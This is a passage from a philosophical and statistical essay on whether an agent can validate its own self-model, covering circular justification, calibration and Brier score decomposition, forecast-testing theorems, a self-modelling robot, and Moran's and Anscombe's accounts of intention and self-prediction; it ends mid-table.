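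Steup himself responds to the problem of the criterion by arguing that perceptual knowledge and knowledge that perception is reliable require each other at the same time, so neither has to come first. Two playing cards can similarly lean together although neither could stand alone. His proposal removes the logical circle, but it doesn't by itself exclude the crystal-ball gazer, whose prophecies and confidence in the ball could support each other in the same way.

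### Doubts that come before the check

Michael Bergmann accepts that some circular support is worthless and tries to say which. In his example, a juror who doubts the trustworthiness of a witness named Hank declares himself convinced after another juror mentions overhearing Hank claim to be trustworthy. He is relying on the very source he doubts. Bergmann calls circularity "malignant" when the person seriously doubts the source beforehand, or should, where doubting means disbelieving that it is trustworthy or withholding judgement. Otherwise, the circularity is "benign". He argues that anyone who rejects scepticism and thinks that some beliefs are justified without inference must accept that some circular support is good.

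Bondy changes the example so that the juror is trusting, with no doubts about Hank and no reason for any. He also suggests making Hank a passer-by whom the juror asks for directions, to remove any suspicion that the courtroom creates. Hank's assurance that he is reliable still seems to Bondy to give the juror no reason to believe it. Delaplante and Alexander are less sure. If Hank said he was bad at directions, most people would trust his directions less, so his saying he is good at them might count slightly in his favour. They have a point, because on Barnett's island a "yes" did count slightly in the speaker's favour when the alternative to a knight was a fool, but the juror took Hank's assurance as much stronger support than that.

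Roxanne and her fuel gauge are a harder case for Bergmann. She had no doubts about the gauge and no grounds for any, yet she learned nothing about its reliability from ten days of readings. The absence of doubt is therefore not enough to make circular support legitimate. Bergmann's distinction works better for identifying when circular support is illegitimate. A doctor with evidence that his diagnoses are unreliable cannot regain grounds for trusting them by reviewing them with the same judgement, because that evidence also undermines every verdict he reaches in the review.

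Bondy also finds it puzzling that, on Bergmann's account, a sceptic could acquire justified beliefs by worrying less. The puzzle is less serious than it looks because Bergmann's definition covers doubts that a person *should* have, so someone with good evidence against her self-model gains no justification by forgetting that evidence. Only a person whose doubts are groundless could gain justification by dropping them, and dropping groundless doubts seems sensible.

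A specific doubt also leaves an agent with other abilities it can rely on. Evidence that a programmer misjudges finished code is not evidence that she misreads test results, so she can use the results to find out how bad her judgement is. A doubt about her reasoning would be much worse, since she would need to reason to investigate it.

The right response is less clear when the challenge comes from someone who forms beliefs differently. Lynch and Silva imagine Susan, who trusts her eyes, meeting Sally, who concludes from every appearance that she is in the Matrix and that what she seems to see isn't there. Sally still acts as if it were there and gets along very well. Either could compile a flawless tally. Susan has read Alston and compiled hers, but meeting Sally shakes her, and she suspends judgement about her way of forming beliefs.

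Lynch and Silva think nobody could blame Susan. If Alston is right, though, she has justification for trusting her eyes and justifiably believes that she has it. She is then refusing to believe something she believes she has justification to believe, which they regard as a kind of hypocrisy that is always blameworthy. Bergmann might answer that Susan ought to be in doubt, so she can no longer rely on her tally. Lynch and Silva see no reason why she ought to be, since any reflective person already knew a rival method was possible. They conclude that Alston's position has worse consequences than he realised. Two programmers who disagree about a fix are seldom in Susan's situation, because both will usually accept the result of a test.

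### Hearing a witness out

The juror relies on a single remark from Hank, but a witness usually says much more. In his 2013 paper, Steup calls it "foolish" to use a crystal ball to confirm its own reliability, since crystal balls are plainly unreliable, and "dogmatic" to think a witness is reliable solely because he says he is. But he thinks a listener can judge a witness's reliability by critically examining a rich body of his testimony, even though all the evidence comes from that witness.

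Unlike Roxanne with her gauge, a careful listener who hears a witness describe a street accident for an hour could come to trust him either more or less from his testimony alone. He might place the van on the left and later on the right, or he might keep his distances consistent however the questions are put. He might be certain about the colour of the van and admit that he never saw the driver.

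An agent can check its own record for inconsistencies in the same way. The programmer might find that she estimated two days for a job on Monday and two weeks for the same job on Wednesday, with no new information in between, or that she was 90% sure of finishing each of two jobs that she could not possibly have finished together. Either discovery would show a fault in her forecasting without any outside check. If she finds no such inconsistencies, she has some reason to trust her forecasts more, but only to the extent that the faults she was worried about would have produced them. The philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested that eyesight that failed at random would produce detectable inconsistencies, as a randomly failing gauge would. But this test would miss a steady bias, because the forecasts of someone who always expects to finish in half the time she needs will be consistent with one another.

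So critical listening has some value for an agent with no reason to doubt its self-model. If the agent does have a reason, the value of critical listening depends on what the doubt is about. If a colleague says the programmer's estimates are erratic, she can look for erratic ones in her log, but rereading the estimates alone will not help if the colleague says every one of them is too optimistic.

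### Trust that nobody has to earn

Some philosophers think that trust in our faculties needs no supporting argument, circular or otherwise. Reid counted the reliability of our faculties among his first principles, self-evident truths that we know directly through what he called common sense. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if Reid is asked how we know that common sense is reliable, he can only answer that we know it by common sense. This makes knowledge of our own reliability even easier to get than a tally of past predictions does, but it is uncomfortably close to judging a man's honesty by asking him whether he is honest.

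In the notebooks published as *On Certainty*, Wittgenstein compared some propositions to the hinges of a door. Just as a door can turn only if its hinges stay put, we can investigate something only if we leave other things undoubted. He seems to include the reliability of our sources of belief among these. In his view, we neither know nor justify such propositions, because they make knowledge and justification possible. He may even have thought that they are neither true nor false. That is hard to accept for "sense perception is reliable", which looks like an ordinary claim that could be false.

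Crispin Wright accepts that there are hinges and treats them as genuine claims. He argues that people have an "entitlement" to take the reliability of perception for granted, a kind of justification they do not have to earn by gathering evidence. He agrees with the sceptic that people must have justification for trusting perception before it can justify any particular belief, but he thinks they have it by default, so no regress begins.

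Duncan Pritchard objects that Wright has shown only that trusting our faculties is practically rational, which the sceptic never denied. Wright argues mainly that inquiry would stop if we refused to take anything for granted, but a person can have an excellent practical reason for an assumption without having any reason to think it true.

Wright answers that justification is limited by its nature. All that we achieve in inquiry is achieved within those limits, and trying to get beyond them would produce "cognitive paralysis" without making anything more secure. In 1993 Alston made an openly practical argument. He said that we cannot look into any question without some way of forming beliefs, and that if we replaced our established ways with new ones, we would have no noncircular defence of those either. He had given up this argument by 2005. Pritchard's objection seems to me correct as far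 as it goes, but it gives no reason to prefer some other way of forming beliefs, and an agent reviewing its own record needs such a reason before it stops trusting its memory or its eyes.

Such default trust also has limits. A programmer reviewing her forecasts has to assume that she can read her notes and reason about them, but she can leave open whether she is a good judge of deadlines. An entitlement based on what inquiry requires therefore covers the faculties she uses in the review, but not her high opinion of her own punctuality. A specific doubt can narrow the entitlement further. If she remembers promising a fix by Thursday but finds a note in her own handwriting promising it by Tuesday, she can no longer take her memory of her forecasts for granted. For the rest of the review, she has to rely on the notes and any records of when each job was finished.

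## The view that recorded outcomes can judge a self-model

Unlike Roxanne, a programmer with dated notes of her forecasts and a record of when she finished each job can compare what she expected with what happened. Her opinion of herself can no longer alter either one. People who study forecasting think this is enough to remove the circularity. People judge a weather forecaster by checking his recorded forecasts against the rain gauge, not by asking him whether he is any good. On this view, an agent can judge her self-model like any other forecaster if she fixes each prediction in advance and something other than the self-model establishes the outcome.

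### Checking one method against others

Fleisher defends a philosophical version of this view in *Method Coherence and Epistemic Circularity*. The paper keeps reliabilism but adds the condition that a method can justify a belief only if it has passed tests against the person's other methods. Two methods pass such a test when they lead to beliefs about the same time that match or strongly support each other. For example, you can learn that an end table is there by seeing it or by stubbing your toe on it in the dark. Predictions can be tested this way too. If a crystal gazer predicts that you will meet a beautiful stranger this week, your eyes, ears and memory can show by Sunday that he was wrong.

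Roxanne fails the condition on the first morning, because she has never checked her gauge against anything. The gazer who stays vague to avoid refutation also fails it, since the particular things people later see and hear give a vague prediction little support. A programmer who predicts that a job "will go fine" has the same problem, which she can avoid by predicting something that could turn out to be wrong, such as that the tests will pass by noon on Friday.

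Somebody must also have observed the outcomes in the record. Fleisher endorses the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg's "No Feedback" rule. Under this rule, someone who has seen a hundred black ravens may infer that the next one will be black, but may not use that unseen raven as evidence to become surer about the one after it. The programmer breaks the rule if she never hears back about a job and records a success because she expected one.

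The methods check one another, with no master method to check them all. Fleisher compares this to people setting their watches by one another before an operation, without a standard clock. The support is therefore still circular, but Fleisher accepts it as an improvement on a single method that supports itself. That seems fair, but the improvement depends on there being several methods, and Fleisher concedes that philosophers have no agreed way to distinguish one method from another. The condition also requires only that the tests took place, not that the person knows about them. Small children can therefore meet it, since they pass many such tests without noticing. An agent that wants to validate its self-model needs more, because it has to know how the tests came out.

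### A robot with fifteen pictures of its body

In 2006 three engineers at Cornell University demonstrated a robot that tested models of itself by moving. It had four legs, eight motorised joints, and sensors for its joint angles and the tilt of its body, but no information about how its parts fitted together. It first made an arbitrary movement and recorded how its body tilted. The software then generated 15 candidate self-models, each a different arrangement of limbs that might have produced that tilt. It searched for a movement for which the candidates' predicted tilts differed most, and the robot made that movement. After 16 rounds, the software used the most accurate candidate to plan a way of walking.

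The engineers ran 30 trials of this procedure and 30 trials each of two versions in which the robot moved at random, with the same number of movements and about the same amount of computing. The robot worked out the correct arrangement of its limbs notably more often when it made the movements for which its candidate models predicted different results. When it lost the lower part of one leg, the same procedure could detect the shortened limb and produce a new gait.

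A person can also test herself this way. Suppose the programmer has missed several deadlines and cannot tell whether she is slow with unfamiliar code or with all code. A job in code she knows well will help her decide. Another job in unfamiliar code will teach her little, because she should expect to be late either way.

A separate channel can be part of the agent, as the robot's tilt sensors were. Their readings could be used to test the candidate self-models because none of the candidates influenced them. By contrast, the Qwen model's assessments of its own attempts were not separate from the ability being tested.

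Even with accurate sensors, the robot could not establish that its final self-model was true. The engineers could check the model by looking at the robot's legs, but the robot's software could only measure how much the candidate models disagreed. Candidates that have passed every test so far can agree with one another and still be wrong. Across the 30 trials, the amount of disagreement was a moderate guide to how wrong the candidates were, with a rank correlation of 0.425, where 1 would be a perfect match.

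### Scoring a hundred forecasts

The robot could compare a predicted tilt directly with a measured one. A forecast of 80% is harder to check, because neither a success nor a failure contradicts it. The usual solution is to check many forecasts together. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, describes taking all the days on which a forecaster gave roughly the same probability of rain and finding the proportion on which it rained. A forecaster is calibrated if that proportion matches the forecast at every level of probability, so that 70% of the events given a 70% chance occur. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock on pundits who failed this check badly. Optimists gave rosy ten-year scenarios a 65% chance, but only 15% came true, while pessimists gave bleak ones a 70% chance, and only 12% came true.

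A calibrated forecaster may still know little about individual cases, though. Foster and Hart's *Calibeating* (2023) gives the example of a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% and 0% on alternate days and is always right. Another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but only the first can tell you whether to take an umbrella. The second has no resolution, where resolution means the extent to which a forecaster's different probabilities separate cases with different outcome frequencies.

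The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score combines these two qualities with a third quantity that does not depend on the forecaster. Suppose there are N forecasts, of which nₖ gave the probability pₖ. Let oₖ be the frequency of success in that group and o the frequency of success overall. Then:

Brier score = Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − oₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − o)² + o(1 − o)

Forecasters call the three terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty. "Reliability" here measures calibration error, so lower is better, unlike for resolution.

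Suppose that the programmer forecasts 100 jobs, and a test suite that someone else wrote decides which ones succeed. She gives 80% to 50 of the jobs and succeeds on 30. She gives 40% to the other 50 and succeeds on 20. Half of all the jobs succeed, so o is 0.5, and the terms are:

- Reliability: ½ × (0.8 − 0.6)² + ½ × (0.4 − 0.4)² = 0.02
- Resolution: ½ × (0.6 − 0.5)² + ½ × (0.4 − 0.5)² = 0.01
- Uncertainty: 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25

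Her Brier score is 0.02 − 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26.

All of the calibration error comes from the jobs she marked 80%, so her self-model is accurate about her weaker prospects but overestimates her stronger ones. The resolution term shows that she can partly tell the two kinds of job apart, since she did better where she expected to. But her resolution is only 4% of the 0.25 that a forecaster who knew every outcome would have reached.

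The uncertainty term reflects the mix of jobs, not how well she predicted their outcomes. If 90% of the jobs had succeeded, it would have been 0.09. Comparing raw Brier scores therefore cannot show that one agent knows itself better than another if they worked on different batches of jobs.

Someone who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25 and beaten her, with perfect calibration and no resolution at all. Yet her forecasts contain information that the constant forecast lacks, as becomes clear if she changes every 80% to 60%:

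| Forecasts | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 40%, as she gave them | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 60% and 40%, after correction | 0 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 50% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* defines the reliability and resolution terms by comparing scores in this way. The reliability term is how much her score would improve if she corrected her numbers, here 0.26 − 0.24. The resolution term is how much better her corrected forecasts score than a constant forecast of the overall success rate, here 0.25 − 0.24.

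Poor reliability and poor resolution are different faults in a self-model. Zhu and Ebert point out in their account of forecast verification that statistical correction can always repair reliability but can never improve resolution. A forecaster can even correct reliability as she goes. Foster and Hart prove that if she replaces each intended forecast with the success rate on earlier occasions when she intended the same one, she lowers her Brier score in the long run by at least the full calibration error of her intended forecasts, whatever the outcomes.

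The procedure corrects the numbers but may leave the self-model unchanged. The programmer could go on feeling 80% sure and write down 60% based on her log. Her employer would have better forecasts, but her own expectation would still be wrong.

Seidenfeld (1985), in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules*, also warns that aiming directly for calibration over a short run encourages forecasters to hedge by retreating to the more predictable frequencies of some larger class of cases. The programmer might be 80% sure of a particular job but say 50%, because about half of her jobs succeed and 50% is the safer forecast. The Brier score gives her no such incentive. If the job really has an 80% chance of success, she can expect a score of 0.16 by saying 80% and 0.25 by saying 50%. A scoring rule is called "proper" if nobody can expect to do better than by stating the true probability.

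### How much a hundred jobs can settle

Fifty jobs are enough to discredit the programmer's 80% estimate. If her true chance of success on each job had been 80%, she should have expected 40 successes, and she would have had 30 or fewer in about one in a thousand batches of 50. Six successes in ten jobs would also be a 60% success rate, but someone with a true 80% chance gets six or fewer about 12% of the time.

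Her apparently perfect calibration at 40% is weak evidence, because 20 successes in 50 jobs are compatible with a true chance anywhere from about 28% to 54%. The evidence of resolution is also weak. If every job had had a 50% chance of success, whichever of the two labels she gave it, the groups would still have differed by ten or more successes about 6% of the time.

Her loss to the constant 50% forecast is the least conclusive result. If two more of the jobs she marked 80% had succeeded, she would have scored 0.248 and beaten it. So after 100 jobs, she can be confident that her self-model overestimates her chances on the jobs she rates most likely to succeed, but not that it is worse than having no self-model.

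The corrected score of 0.24 is also too good to expect next time. She chose 60% using the same results she then scored it on, so the correction reflects chance in that batch as well as her abilities. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* finds that decomposing a finite record overstates what correction could achieve.

Dividing the record more finely makes this worse. If she gave every job a different probability, each group would contain a single success or a single failure. Her resolution would reach its maximum of 0.25, even if she had chosen the probabilities at random. This is why Foster and Vohra make their forecaster choose from a fixed, finite list of probabilities.

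All these calculations treat the jobs as independent trials. Seidenfeld argues that a calibration survey is useless if nobody considers how its questions are connected. Fifty jobs that all depend on one unstable database are closer to one trial than to 50, and one bad week for that database could explain the gap between 80% and 60%.

### Passing without knowing anything

A longer record would reduce the role of luck, but it would not guarantee that a good forecaster looks good. Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster must expect to be calibrated in the long run. Oakes (1985) later showed, in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, that no coherent forecaster can be calibrated for every possible sequence of events.

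For any forecaster, Oakes's proof constructs a world in which events never occur at the frequency she forecasts. If she gives an event a chance of 50% or less, its actual chance is 50 percentage points higher. If she gives it more than 50%, its actual chance is the one she assigned to its not happening. Events she gives 40% therefore occur 90% of the time, and events she gives 80% occur 20% of the time. Oakes was writing about forecasters who follow the rules of probability, but the construction works against any rule that turns a history into a definite number.

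This matters little for forecasts of rain, which don't affect the weather, but people do respond to forecasts about themselves. Suppose the programmer relaxes and fails whenever she gives herself a 50% or higher chance of success, and works through the night and succeeds whenever she gives herself less. Any forecast she makes will then be off by at least 50 percentage points. An accurate forecast would be possible if her effort changed gradually with her forecast. For example, if her chance of success fell steadily from 90% when she forecast 0% to 40% when she forecast 100%, a forecast of 60% would be exactly right.

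Forecasters can get round Oakes's result if they are allowed to randomise their forecasts. In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) treat forecasting as a game against an opponent called Nature, which picks the outcomes. They prove that Nature can always make a forecaster who does not randomise miscalibrated, but that a forecaster who randomises can bring her stated probabilities as close as she likes to the observed frequencies, whatever Nature does.

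Their 2011 survey gives a short proof. The forecaster picks from a list such as 0%, 10%, 20%, and her loss is her calibration error. Suppose Nature had to reveal its plan beforehand, including any dice it meant to roll. She could then work out the chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest number on her list, and over a long run her error would be small. So she has a good reply to every plan Nature could reveal. The minimax theorem of game theory then implies that she also has a single randomised strategy that does equally well on average against all plans, without knowing Nature's plan in advance.

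She needs only the record of past forecasts and outcomes to do this, not knowledge of meteorology, but it takes time. Gupta and Ramdas (2022) prove in *Faster online calibration without randomization* that the error of such strategies shrinks in general no faster than one over the square root of the number of forecasts, so she needs four times as many forecasts to halve the error.

The theorem assumes that the outcome does not depend on the result of the forecaster's random draw. The programmer who relaxes when she is confident violates this assumption, because her effort depends on the number she ends up writing, and randomising will not make her calibrated.

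For other agents, the theorem means that passing a calibration test does not show that they have a meaningful self-model. An agent could pass by adjusting its forecasts to fit the record, without knowing what makes one job harder than another. Finer checks, such as examining only the jobs that followed a failure, would not reliably expose such an agent. Alvaro Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra showed that a randomising forecaster can satisfy any countable list of such checks, even an infinite one.

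Sandroni proved a more general result in 2003, which Foster and Vohra also explain. If a test is announced in advance, reaches a verdict after a fixed number of forecasts, and seldom rejects a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, then a forecaster who knows nothing can pass it just as often. For example, if the programmer says 80% for a single job and fails, a test that rejected her would also reject, one time in five, someone who knew that her chance was exactly 80%. To avoid this, the test must be lenient, and a forecaster who knows nothing can then pass by saying 50%.

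Keeping the test secret offers limited protection. An ignorant forecaster can treat a secret test as a lottery over possible tests. If each of those tests is fair to knowledgeable forecasters, the lottery is also fair to them, so the theorem still applies.

These results are about what is possible in the worst case, and bluffing may be very difficult in practice. Lance Fortnow and Vohra devised a simple test in which the outcomes can spell out a large number followed by its factors. Anyone can check the factors by multiplying, but a forecaster who doesn't know the process would have to find them to pass, which much of modern cryptography assumes is infeasible. Foster and Vohra conclude that people should be suspicious when a vastly complicated forecaster passes a simple test. Other researchers have found tests that ignorant forecasters cannot pass if the process is one a forecaster can eventually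 finish learning about. That assumption seems reasonable for a programmer whose skills change slowly, but it has to come from somewhere other than the test.

### What a rival forecaster adds

The Brier score is harder to fake than calibration because it also reflects resolution, which is why Foster and Hart recommend it for testing expertise. But no fixed score counts as good, so the programmer can't judge her 0.26 without knowing how predictable her jobs were. If every job were a coin toss, nobody could expect to score better than 0.25 and hers would be respectable, but it would be poor if a colleague could have predicted most of the results.

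The programmer's forecasts can be compared with someone else's forecasts of the same jobs. An outside baseline is a prediction of an agent's behaviour that someone makes without consulting the agent, for instance from the job descriptions and the agent's past results. If a colleague does this for the same 100 jobs and scores 0.15, the jobs were far more predictable than the programmer's own forecasts suggested, and she would do better to ask her colleague.

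Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed another check, cross-calibration, which requires two sets of forecasts. It tests each forecaster's calibration on the cases where the other gave a particular forecast. For example, the programmer may give some jobs an 80% chance of success while her colleague gives them 30%. If she knows her true chances, about 80% of those jobs should succeed. If 30% succeed, her colleague knew something about her that she did not. Foster and Vohra report that an ignorant forecaster cannot be sure of passing this test. They also report that when one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, another simple test can identify that forecaster after a fixed number of cases.

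The advantage holds only if the programmer doesn't know how her colleague makes his forecasts. If she knows his method and how the comparison will work, the method and the comparison together amount to a test announced in advance, and Sandroni's result applies again. It may also be that neither of them knows the true probabilities. Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni showed that two such forecasters, without consulting each other, can each produce false forecasts that pass a comparative test. A comparison can therefore show that one picture of the programmer is better than another even though both are wrong.

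Which forecaster scores better may even depend on the scoring rule. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) studied the effect of replacing the Brier score with other bounded proper rules. A forecaster whose calibration error disappears in the long run under the Brier score also has none in the long run under any of the other rules. But a forecaster that beats a rival under the Brier score may not do so under another rule. In one of their examples, both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, and one does at least as well as the other by the Brier score but not by a different rule.

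This matters because every decision that relies on forecasts has its own scoring rule. Suppose a manager should give the programmer only jobs on which she has at least a 70% chance of success. He trusts her forecasts and assigns her the 50 jobs she marked 80%, but she succeeds at only 60% of them. With her corrected forecasts, he would have assigned her none of them. Foster and Hart prove that the calibration error, measured by the scoring rule that fits the decision, equals the average loss from acting on the forecasts as given instead of choosing the best fixed response to each forecast in hindsight. So the manager has good reason to want a calibrated programmer, even though calibration does not show that she understands herself.

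### Someone still has to read the result

A critic may say that this check is still circular, only less directly, because the programmer has to trust her eyes when she reads the test results, her arithmetic when she scores them, and whoever kept the log.

The agent can reply that doubt about her judgement of her own abilities does not extend to her reading of the word "failed" on a screen, which other people can read too. Recorded outcomes can therefore be used to test her self-model without relying on it, provided that she is entitled to trust her perception and memory by default, as defenders of circular support maintain.

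That trust need not be complete. Suppose the test suite reports the wrong result for a random 10% of jobs, regardless of her forecasts. A true success rate of 60% would be recorded as about 58%, and 40% as about 42%. The errors slightly narrow the gap between her two groups, but 58% is still far below the 80% she forecast.

Errors that depend on her forecasts are much more dangerous. Suppose an examiner reads her estimate before judging her work and, on the jobs she marked 80%, wrongly passes half of the 20 patches that failed. The record now shows 40 successes out of 50, so her 80% appears perfectly calibrated, and a longer record would only make this false result look more secure. The examiner should judge the patches without seeing her forecasts, and someone else could re-examine a sample of those he passed.

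## The view that agents decide what they will do rather than predict it

Hiding the programmer's forecasts from the examiner keeps them from influencing his verdicts, but nobody can hide them from the programmer herself, and what she says on Monday may affect how hard she works on Tuesday. Some philosophers have a more basic objection to comparing her forecasts with weather forecasts. They think that when she says "I'll start with the tests", she is usually telling you what she has decided to do, and that she doesn't have to wait and watch herself to learn what she intends.

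### Looking outward to learn your own mind

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge*, most philosophers accept that people can grasp their own mental states in a way that nobody else can. Philosophers traditionally pictured this as looking inward, which is what "introspection" literally means. Gareth Evans suggested looking outward instead. In a passage that Gertler (2011) quotes in *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief*, Evans imagines being asked whether he thinks there is going to be a third world war. To answer, he considers the same facts about the world that he would consider if asked whether there will be one.

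Philosophers call the question "Do I believe p?" transparent to the question "Is p true?", because you answer the first by answering the second. The Blog of the APA's *Seeing Through Ourselves* (2025) counts transparency accounts among the more promising explanations of self-knowledge from the last two decades. These accounts suit beliefs better than sensations, since no fact about the outside world settles whether you have an itch. Alex Byrne argues in his half of Byrne and Boyle's *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* that the account also covers intentions.

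Richard Moran built a theory of self-knowledge on this idea. *Precis of Authority and Estrangement* (Moran, 2004) distinguishes two kinds of question a person can ask about herself. She answers a theoretical question, such as "What was I about to do?", by discovering a state of mind that already exists, and a deliberative question, such as "What am I going to do now?", by making up her mind.

Moran argues that you can legitimately answer the question of whether you believe it will rain by weighing the reasons for expecting rain, because that is how you form the belief. Once you reach a conclusion, you can therefore say what you believe without looking for evidence about yourself. He calls such a statement an "avowal". It has a special authority because you form the belief and are responsible for it. An observer with a lot of evidence about you might report your beliefs accurately, but couldn't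 form them for you.

Moran doesn't claim that logic forces anyone to answer this way. A woman might conclude from her coldness toward her brother that she believes he cheated her, while seeing no reason to think he did. She would know her belief much as a therapist might, and Moran describes someone in that position as alienated from the belief.

Even under this theory, parts of a self-model can be tested against past results. One of Moran's own examples of a deliberative question is "What do I think about the chances of getting there on time?" If the programmer concludes that she has an 80% chance of finishing a job, she may know with full authority that this is what she thinks. But she can still be wrong about her chances, and the record of finished jobs can show it.

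### When the act is at fault

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, contrasts "I am going to be sick", which is usually a prediction, with "I am going to take a walk", which usually expresses an intention, although the grammar is the same. *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31* explains that a single sentence can be used either way. "I am going to fail this exam" could be a prediction by a student who hasn't revised, or an expression of intention by one who wants to annoy his parents. The first student would defend his statement with evidence that he will fail, and the second with reasons for failing.

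The two kinds of statement can also go wrong in different ways. In Anscombe's best-known example, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. Suppose the man comes home with margarine. If the detective has written "butter", his record is mistaken and he should correct it. If the shopping list says "butter", the man has made a mistake in his shopping, and changing the list to "margarine" would not fix it. Anscombe credits Theophrastus, Aristotle's successor, with the principle that the mistake in such a case is in the performance, not in the judgement. *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge ‘without Observation’* tries to resolve some puzzles about her use of this principle by explaining what she meant by "practical knowledge", the knowledge people have of what they are intentionally doing.

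This complicates any attempt to score self-predictions. Suppose the programmer says she will write the tests first, then gets impatient and doesn't. A forecaster would mark the statement wrong, but she may think the statement was fine and that she should go back and write the tests. If she skipped them because the customer had cancelled the job, neither the statement nor skipping the tests was a mistake. A log that records only that she didn't do what she said treats these cases the same, although they have different implications for her model of herself.

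Still, an agent could use this distinction to excuse every failure. A programmer who blames every broken resolution on poor performance will never learn that she breaks most of them. One forgotten item reflects only on that afternoon's shopping, but if the man brings home margarine every week, his list is a poor guide to what he will buy.

### Gamblers, voters and people who interrupt

Jean-Paul Sartre described a gambler who has sincerely resolved to stop gambling, but finds at the gaming table that yesterday's resolution does not prevent him from playing, so he has to decide again. Moran uses the gambler to show how the two ways of looking at oneself can conflict. Given his history, the gambler should expect to play. But if he answers "Will you play tonight?" with "Probably, I usually do", he treats his own choice as though it were somebody else's. If he answers "No, I've decided", he may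 be ignoring what he knows about himself. Moran says that each answer can look like an evasion from the other point of view.

In *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear*, Moran responds to two of his critics, Heal and Reginster, who asked what is supposed to be wrong with taking a spectator's view of oneself, and whether doing so is already a way of avoiding responsibility. It is hard to see why it must be. A gambler who has decided to quit but expects to give in can use that prediction to carry out his decision, for example by leaving his bank card with his sister. He would have no reason to do so if he trusted his decision completely.

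People's statements about whether they will vote can differ widely from their voting habits. Greenwald, Klinger and colleagues (1988), in *The Self-Prophecy Effect*, telephoned registered voters in Seattle one or two days before a primary election and asked some of them to predict whether they would vote. Among those who had voted in only one or two of the previous five elections, 75% said yes. The turnout figures imply that about 18 of the 70 participants in this group voted, so at most about half of their predictions were right. Someone who predicted from their records alone that none of them would vote would have been right 74% of the time.

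These people may have understood themselves better than their answers suggest. Spangenberg and Greenwald (1999), in *Social Influence by Requesting Self-Prophecy*, suspect that many of them knew they were unlikely to vote but said yes because it is the respectable answer. A stated self-prediction can misrepresent what the speaker expects, which is another reason not to take people's statements about themselves on trust.

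Some dispositions never come up for decision. The programmer may constantly interrupt her colleagues without having noticed it. If she considers whether to interrupt people, she will conclude that she shouldn't, but she needs a recording or a candid colleague to find out whether she does.

The decision view seems right about a limited but important range of cases, in which the agent has not yet decided what to do and usually carries out her decisions. A record of her past conduct can show whether she usually carries them out.

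### Announcements that change the odds

If deciding can make a statement come true, so can making the statement. Let p be the probability that an agent announces for some action, and let f(p) be the chance that it acts after announcing p. The announcement is accurate only if

f(p) = p.

Mathematicians call a value that satisfies this condition a fixed point. The problem is easy for rain forecasts, because f has the same value whatever the forecaster announces. If the chance of rain is 30%, the only accurate announcement is 30%.

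#### One accurate announcement

Suppose the programmer's chance of finishing a job rises with her announced confidence p, so that f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. Her chance is 20% if she announces 0% and 70% if she announces 100%. The only accurate announcement is 40%, the solution of p = 0.2 + 0.5p.

This rule would also produce the record of 100 jobs described in the previous section, with 60% successes on the jobs she marked 80% and 40% on those she marked 40%. All the jobs might have been equally hard, with her announcements producing the difference. Her forecasts would then have some resolution even though she knew nothing about which jobs were easier, whereas the natural explanation in the previous section was that she could partly tell easier jobs from harder ones.

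The two explanations call for different corrections. If the jobs differ, she should change each 80% to 60%. If her announcements affect her success rate, announcing 60% lowers it to 50%, announcing 50% lowers it to 45%, and announcing 45% lowers it to 42.5%. Each correction halves the remaining distance to 40%, so her forecasts become more accurate while she finishes fewer jobs. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* describes the same drift in an imaginary forecasting machine. People keep asking it the same question, and it adjusts each answer for how they will respond to the last one, until it reaches an answer that stays true after they hear it.

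She could test this by tossing a coin before each job to decide whether to announce 80% or 40%. If the success rates were still near 60% and 40%, the announcements would be causing the difference. The test isn't perfect, since a number she got from a coin may affect her less than one she believes.

The Brier score also stops rewarding accuracy here, because it is a proper scoring rule only if her announcement doesn't affect the probability that she finishes. With this f, her expected score is 0.2 + 0.1p, and lower scores are better. Announcing 40%, which is accurate, gives her 0.24, while announcing 0% gives her 0.20, even though she then finishes 20% of the jobs. An employer who paid her for a low Brier score would therefore reward her for announcing 0% and finishing fewer jobs.

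#### No accurate announcement

An agent that does the opposite of whatever it announces cannot accurately announce what it will do. If it announces that it will act, it doesn't, so f(1) = 0, and if it announces that it won't, it does, so f(0) = 1. The programmer from the earlier discussion of calibration, who relaxes when she is confident, is an agent of this kind.

A colleague who knows that the agent does the opposite of what it announces can predict its action perfectly after hearing the announcement. Even the agent could know privately that it will say one thing and do the other, provided that only the announcement, and not its private expectation, triggers the reversal.

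The case also depends on a jump in f, which is why the programmer could forecast accurately once her effort changed gradually. If an agent can announce any probability p, and f(p) changes without jumping as p rises from 0 to 1, at least one announcement must be accurate. This is because f(p) is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 1 when p = 1, so it must equal p for some value of p from 0 to 1.

#### Two accurate announcements

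Finally, suppose the programmer says each morning whether she will work late, answering only yes or no, and always does what she said. Then f(1) = 1 and f(0) = 0, so either answer would be accurate, and after 200 mornings she has a perfect record.

Her record would have been just as perfect if she had chosen each answer by tossing a coin. Someone who treats her as a forecaster would therefore be wrong to take it as evidence that she can detect facts about herself that were settled before she answered, such as whether she was already going to stay late. The record does show that she keeps her word, at least about working late. This is useful to know about oneself, and she could have disproved it on any of those days by going back on her answer.

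### Errors that erase themselves

The psychologist Steven Sherman found something like this in three experiments that he published in 1980. He asked some people to predict whether they would agree to a request, and later gave them the chance to do so. Others faced the request without having predicted anything. Spangenberg and Greenwald collected the results:

| Request | People | Agreed without predicting | Predicted they would agree | Agreed after predicting |
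|---|---|---|---|---|
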